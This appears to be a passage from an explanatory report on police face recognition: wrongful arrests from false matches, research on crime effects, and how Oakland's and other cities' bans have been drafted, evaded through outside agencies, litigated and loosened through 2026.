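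All of these are minimum figures, because people can be arrested and even convicted without learning that police used face recognition. There is also no national count of searches, so no one can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest. The known cases are more useful for understanding how the mistakes happen.

The fifteenth person on the ACLU's list is Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Florida. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who was a regular at a local restaurant, and a face recognition search wrongly pointed to Dillon, who lived five hours away. According to the ACLU of Florida, which represents him, police then used his picture in a photo lineup. Dillon told them he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of license plate reader records found no sign of his car near the restaurant. Police left this out of their arrest warrant application,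 and also left out that the suspect was a regular. They got the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail. He is now suing the city's police department and two sheriff's offices.

This is Dillon's side of the case, and no court has tested it yet. If it is accurate, police had several good reasons to doubt the match before they arrested him.

The least obvious failure happens when police put a face search match in a lineup. A lineup normally provides some independent evidence, because police have usually chosen the suspect for reasons other than his appearance. After a face search, they have chosen him because he looks like the person in the picture. The other people in the lineup probably look less like the culprit, so even if the suspect is innocent, an honest witness may well pick him. This appears to confirm the software's result, but the witness has mostly repeated its mistake.

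Kaplan's memo had warned about this, and that warning has held up much better than the memo's error rates. Her examples, as Smith summarized them, included New York police who put a man in a lineup solely because of a face search, and an officer in Washington, D.C., who showed a witness a printout of a "possible match." In a Florida case, the only corroboration was that officers had looked at the photograph themselves.

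Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges in a lawsuit that a detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for check fraud in 2024 based on a face recognition match alone, despite a written police policy against doing so. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit proceed and ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. The ruling may make other officers more careful.

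Even a short investigation can fail to correct a mistake before it does serious damage. US Marshals arrested Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She was wanted for bank thefts in North Dakota. Authorities held her for six months, and she is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). In an earlier case, a woman lost her job because she was arrested and was still trying to recover five years later, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*.

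Most of the known victims are Black. In 2024 the ACLU knew of seven cases, nearly all involving Black people, while Dillon is white. Software bias could explain part of this pattern, but so could police practice. Buolamwini and Gebru cited a 2016 investigation that found African Americans were more likely than others to be subjected to face recognition searches. If police run twice as many searches for one group, that group will have about twice as many false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The arrests are therefore good evidence of unequal harm but weak evidence of how much the algorithms contributed to it.

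### Effects on arrests and crime

Wrongful arrests have to be weighed against the crimes that face recognition helps solve. The Federation of American Scientists noted that investigators have used it to identify suspects, find missing children and support trafficking cases. Amazon made similar claims for Rekognition when BuzzFeed News asked about the ACLU's test. Such cases show that the software can help, but they don't show how many of them police would have solved without it.

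The criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues have tried to measure the overall effect by comparing US cities. In a 2022 article in *Government Information Quarterly*, they found that police use of face recognition was associated with larger racial disparities in arrests. In a 2024 article in *Cities*, they compared changes in violent crime in 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, as police departments adopted the technology at different times. Adoption was followed by lower rates of homicide and other felony violence, without greater racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

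The 2024 result is the best statistical evidence that a ban could do harm. But it's hard to know how much of the reduction to attribute to face recognition, because a department that buys the software may also be buying other technology or changing how its detectives work. City-level figures also don't show whether a match led police to the right person in any given case. I would be wary of applying an average from 268 cities to Oakland, whose police wanted only occasional access to another agency's system.

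### Whether better accuracy weakens the case for a ban

Better accuracy weakens the part of Kaplan's case that depended on error rates. If Oakland were deciding today, the 2018 figures would be a poor reason to reject the best current software, and the Council would have to explain why it could not require a well-tested product and a high match threshold instead.

The wrongful arrests suggest that more accurate software would not be enough. Dillon's arrest resulted from both a false match and police disregarding evidence that the match was false. More accurate software would produce fewer false matches, but officers might trust it more and check its results less. They might also use it more often. If false matches became ten times rarer and police ran ten times as many searches, the software would identify about as many innocent people as before.

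Requiring independent evidence before an arrest would address this problem more directly than a better algorithm would, as long as a lineup built around the match did not count as independent. Investigators would also keep most of the benefit of face recognition. But the rule would work only if officers followed it, and the detective in Florence allegedly did not.

Brian Hofer told KTVU in 2019 that face recognition was "dangerously inaccurate today," but his larger objection was to the power it would give the government if it worked. Accuracy tests cannot resolve that objection, and the technology's improved accuracy since 2019 has made it more pressing.

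## Other cities' bans and whether police obeyed them

By early 2021, enough cities had banned face recognition for reporters to start checking whether police obeyed. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 of the bans. In six of those cities, officials said police could still get results from face recognition that someone else had run.

The main local bans of 2019 and 2020 differ most on that point:

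| City | Passed | Who it covers | Results from outside agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | City departments | Staff may not ask for them; they must log unsolicited ones |
| Somerville | June 2019 | City government | No known exception |
| Oakland | September 2019 | City government | Staff may not ask for them; since 2021 they must destroy unsolicited ones |
| Berkeley | October 2019 | City government | Staff may not ask for them; police may use unsolicited evidence about a specific crime |
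| Alameda | December 2019 | City government | Police may work with them |
| Cambridge | January 2020 | City government | No known exception |
| Boston | June 2020 | City government | Police may have access through other agencies |
| Santa Cruz | June 2020 | City departments | Staff must log and publish unsolicited ones |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City government and private businesses open to the public | No known exception |

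"No known exception" means only that The Markup did not list the city among its six.

Some officials knew about the gaps when they voted. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councilman, supported his city's ban under protest because it exempted software that other police departments produced or shared. "This does not stop facial recognition," he told the meeting. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief and the ACLU disagreed about what the city's ban allowed. The chief told The Markup that the department could use results from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the ban had "no carve-outs" and that officers could not even spend working time on face recognition.

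Santa Cruz's *Surveillance technology ordinance* (2020) is closer to a moratorium. Departments may not use face recognition until the city council finds that it meets the standards of peer-reviewed research, protects everyone's civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias." The last condition is demanding, but the council can lift the ban with a single resolution, whereas Oakland's Council would have to amend its ordinance.

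Portland's ban goes furthest because it covers restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public. In most cities a shop can call the police when its software flags a customer. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying Portland over the measure, and the Oregon Bankers Association asked for an exception so banks could give police evidence about robberies. The city exempted only businesses and agencies, such as Customs and Border Protection at the airport, that need face recognition to comply with other laws.

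California also barred police statewide from using face recognition on body-worn cameras for three years from January 1, 2020, under AB 1215, as EFF noted when Berkeley passed its ban. The law expired at the start of 2023. This didn't change the rules for OPD, because Oakland's ban also covers body-camera video, but it lifted a limit on neighboring agencies, which Oakland's ordinance does not cover.

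### Where the shared wording came from

San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Santa Cruz define face recognition in almost identical words. In the memo proposing its own ban, the Berkeley City Council described San Francisco's approval process for surveillance technology as "modeled upon Berkeley's." Berkeley had an obvious reason to claim credit, but if the memo is right, San Francisco's and Oakland's laws may be similar because both drew on Berkeley's.

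Hofer told the *San Francisco Standard* that he had helped draft San Francisco's ordinance, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* includes a statement from the coalition behind that law, whose members included EFF, Oakland Privacy and Hofer's nonprofit, Secure Justice.

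The ACLU's published model ban cites the laws in Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, so it came after them and cannot have been the original. The model, in ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit*, keeps those laws' list of forbidden acts and their exception for unsolicited results. Unlike Oakland's ordinance, it also bars courts from admitting evidence that police obtained in violation of the ban.

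Oakland seems to have borrowed from Berkeley in turn. Berkeley City Council's *Ordinance No. 7,676-N.S*, which passed 9–0, requires staff to destroy unsolicited results promptly and not use them for any purpose. But it also says that nothing in the chapter limits the use of such information in a criminal investigation, so the rule restricts police very little. Oakland's 2021 amendment has a similar rule but a much narrower exception.

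### Searches that San Francisco police got from others

The first public dispute over compliance came from a San Francisco gun case in September 2020. Police had sent out a bulletin with a photograph of someone they suspected of firing a gun. NCRIC, the regional intelligence center, replied with a name it had found using face recognition software. City officials objected that the ban prevented police from using the identification. The police department told The Markup that several officers had already recognized the suspect.

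NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, said the city's ban did not apply to the center, which runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request. After that statement, an Oakland detective who sends NCRIC a wanted bulletin would find it hard to claim that they didn't expect a face search.

Other San Francisco officers asked for searches directly. In an addendum to its annual surveillance report, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) described four requests by two officers. In May 2020, one officer sent a fusion center (a hub where agencies share intelligence) pictures from two robberies and an assault on an elderly man. In June 2021, another officer sent footage of a stabbing suspect to a fusion center, then asked police in neighboring Daly City for a search six days later. None of the searches produced a match. A San Francisco officer eventually recognized the stabbing suspect from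 a bulletin, and prosecutors brought charges.

Press reports give higher counts. The Washington Post found at least five attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The department apparently counted pictures from two crimes, sent on the same day, as one request; counting them separately gives five. Biometric Update's article on the lawsuit says police admitted to six violations. The sixth may be the gun case.

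The department was slow to tell officers about the ban. The ban took effect in July 2019, but the department didn't hold its first training session until September 2020, and it issued a written bulletin in January 2021. The first officer's requests came before the training and the bulletin. The second officer's requests came almost five months after the bulletin, so lack of notice is a poor excuse for them.

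The wording of San Francisco's ban may also give officers a defense. Unlike Oakland's, it does not list "request" among the forbidden acts, so an officer whose search found nothing could argue there was no violation. As amended, the San Francisco Administrative Code also refers to information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device." Read literally, that excludes another agency's software. But this reading would make the exception for unsolicited results mostly pointless, and the department told officers in a 2021 bulletin that the ban also covered information from "non-city entities."

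The requests came to light partly because outsiders investigated. Secure Justice obtained documents about them in 2021, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The police department disclosed its four requests in February 2023, six weeks after submitting annual reports that did not mention them.

### Austin, Alameda and private systems

Austin police had more success with the same method. Austin bars city employees from using face recognition or information obtained from it, with some exceptions. The Post nevertheless found that Austin police had made 13 requests to police in Leander, a suburb, and that some led to arrests. The Leander police had access to Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs that the company copied from the internet. Austin officers emailed a Leander officer, David Wilson, who ran searches and emailed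 most of the results back. Clearview forbids customers to share accounts, but Wilson shared only results.

Austin officials said they had not known about this and were investigating. The arrests make Austin a harder case for supporters of bans than San Francisco, because breaking the rules there seems to have helped police find suspects.

Oakland detectives could find a similar arrangement in El Cerrito, a few miles to the north. Police there announced in February 2025 that they would test Clearview for a year at a cost of $7,000, according to Contra Costa News' *El Cerrito Police Announces Use of Facial Recognition Software* (2025).

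The *Mercury News* found that police officers in Alameda, next to Oakland, had used Clearview themselves despite their city's ban, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD not true blue when it comes to facial recognition transparency*. The newspaper was following up on data BuzzFeed News published in 2021 on Clearview searches by employees of more than 1,800 public bodies, many of whom were using free trials. *Surveillance and Resistance* recounts that a council member demanded an explanation. Alameda's ban was part of a broader privacy resolution, and the Tenth Amendment Center had called it only a first step. PublicSource reported that Pittsburgh officers also used Clearview after that city's rules took effect.

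The free trials help explain these breaches. Approval rules work best when a department has to ask for money, but an officer can sign up for a trial without telling anyone. In Vallejo, which had no ban, a police spokesperson said commanders did not know their officers had tried Clearview until a reporter asked.

New Orleans police received face recognition alerts without running any searches. A private group ran the software on its own camera network, and when the software detected someone on a wanted list, officers who had downloaded the group's app were notified of the location, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Supporters said this had contributed to a large drop in crime. Shortly before The Washington Post published an investigation, the police department said it would suspend its use of the alerts. Oakland's ban would not let OPD sign up for such alerts.

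### The Secure Justice lawsuit

Secure Justice sued San Francisco in 2024, alleging that police had made more outside searches than they admitted and had failed for four years to submit 42 required use policies. It asked for an audit of the previous five years and a court order against the use of face recognition, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans*. The complaint also covers other departments' activities, including the Human Services Agency's monitoring of social media. Hofer said the police had ignored "every single right-to-cure letter." These letters give the city 30 days to fix a violation before anyone can sue.

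The Voice of San Francisco reported that the case was still pending in autumn 2025, so the additional searches were only an allegation. In an earlier case under the ordinance, EFF and the ACLU sued the city in 2020 over police use of a business district's cameras during the George Floyd protests. They lost in the trial court and on appeal.

On September 30, 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill to stop courts from awarding legal fees to people who win cases under the ordinance. Dorsey argued that the fees encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" and rewarded the activists who had written the law. Hofer helped write it, so the complaint about self-interest is fair. But courts award the fees only to plaintiffs who win, so they give little incentive to bring a baseless case. Without the fees, enforcement would depend mostly on the district attorney, who works with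 the police, and the city attorney, who represents them.

### What is known about Oakland

No violation of the ban by OPD has come to light, but few people have been in a position to find one.

Open Vallejo reported that BuzzFeed's data showed no use of Clearview in Oakland, San Francisco or Berkeley. The data covered only Clearview's software and ended in February 2020, five months after Oakland's ban became law. Three months after the data ended, a San Francisco police officer asked an outside agency for face searches.

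OPD's surveillance reports don't settle the question either. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June 4 lists the department's 2025 reports on license plate readers, drones, infrared cameras, livestream transmitters and the crime laboratory's DNA equipment, but none on face recognition. It also lists no incident in which staff received an unsolicited face match, which they would have to report to the Commission. But police write these reports about themselves, and San Francisco's experience suggests that they can leave out the relevant searches.

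The Commission has had trouble getting records even about tools that OPD uses openly. Hofer began asking for license plate reader records in 2019. In August 2021 OPD admitted that it had not done audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018, The Oaklandside reported. It had also kept scans for two years, although its policy set a six-month limit, and had given the FBI more access than the policy allowed. Hofer sued the city the following month. Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, blamed "missteps and misunderstandings" rather than obstruction.

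OPD also kept a surveillance tool out of public view for much longer. It began using cell-site simulators, which trick phones into revealing their location, in 2006 but did not publicly explain how it used them until 2016.

The lack of evidence is more informative about some violations than others. If OPD had bought face recognition software, there would probably be a contract and a budget item, and activists would have had years to find them, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the department does not own any. But an emailed request to another agency might leave no public trace, especially if the search found nothing. Search logs from NCRIC and San Mateo would be much better evidence about such requests than anything OPD publishes.

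### Where the bans stand in 2026

Oakland's ban, section 9.64.045, appears to still be in force as of December 2026. Neither the June agenda nor the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July 2 lists a proposal to repeal it. A repeal would probably have gone to the Commission before the Council, as the original ban and the 2021 amendment did, but one could have been proposed after July.

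The Council has become more willing to buy other surveillance technology. On December 16, 2025, it voted 7–1 for a $2.25 million, two-year contract with Flock Safety, Local News Matters reported. The contract covers 290 license plate readers, and the plan also lets OPD acquire 40 movable cameras and connect privately owned cameras to its network. The Commission had voted 4–2 against it. Supporters pointed out that OPD had 509 officers, fewer than the 877 a study had recommended.

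The Flock vote did not change the face recognition ban, but it showed that the Council would overrule the Commission when crime and police staffing were the main concerns. The vote also makes the ban more important, because OPD will have much more video of people's faces, much of it in one online system, and searching it for faces would require new software but not new cameras. The Council added five independent audits of the contract. If the auditors check where the video goes, they may produce the first good outside evidence on whether anyone is running face searches on it.

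In 2021 the Commission recommended suspending license plate readers for two years, but in June 2026 it voted 5–0 to endorse OPD's latest report on them. Hofer was no longer a commissioner, though the vice chair, Henry Gage, had spoken in favor of the face recognition ban in 2019. The July agenda included allegations that NCRIC had violated state law by accessing Flock data. The allegations concerned license plates rather than faces, but NCRIC is also the most obvious place for an Oakland detective to send a photograph.

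San Francisco has loosened its approval process more than Oakland has. Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, lets police use a new surveillance tool for a year before submitting a policy, and then keep using it unless the Board of Supervisors votes the policy down. Police used this route to pilot location trackers, according to a 2026 Board of Supervisors ordinance. In October 2026 the city's Police Commission approved new drone rules that critics considered too weak (Kafton 2026, *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say*). Matthew Guariglia of EFF told Xpress Magazine that San Francisco had become "one of the most surveilled cities in the country."

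Proposition E weakened the approval rules around San Francisco's face recognition ban, though KALW described it as weakening the ban itself. The ban is still in the city's code, and a policy on private cameras from the San Francisco Police Department (2023) repeats it.

Bans have spread more slowly since the first wave. By 2024 the Security Industry Association counted bans in 21 cities and counties, plus the state of Vermont, not many more than the 17 bans that The Markup had examined in 2021. Some places have also loosened their bans. Virginia largely banned local police from using face recognition in 2021, then allowed it again under conditions in 2022. New Orleans changed its ban the same year to let police request searches in violent crime cases.
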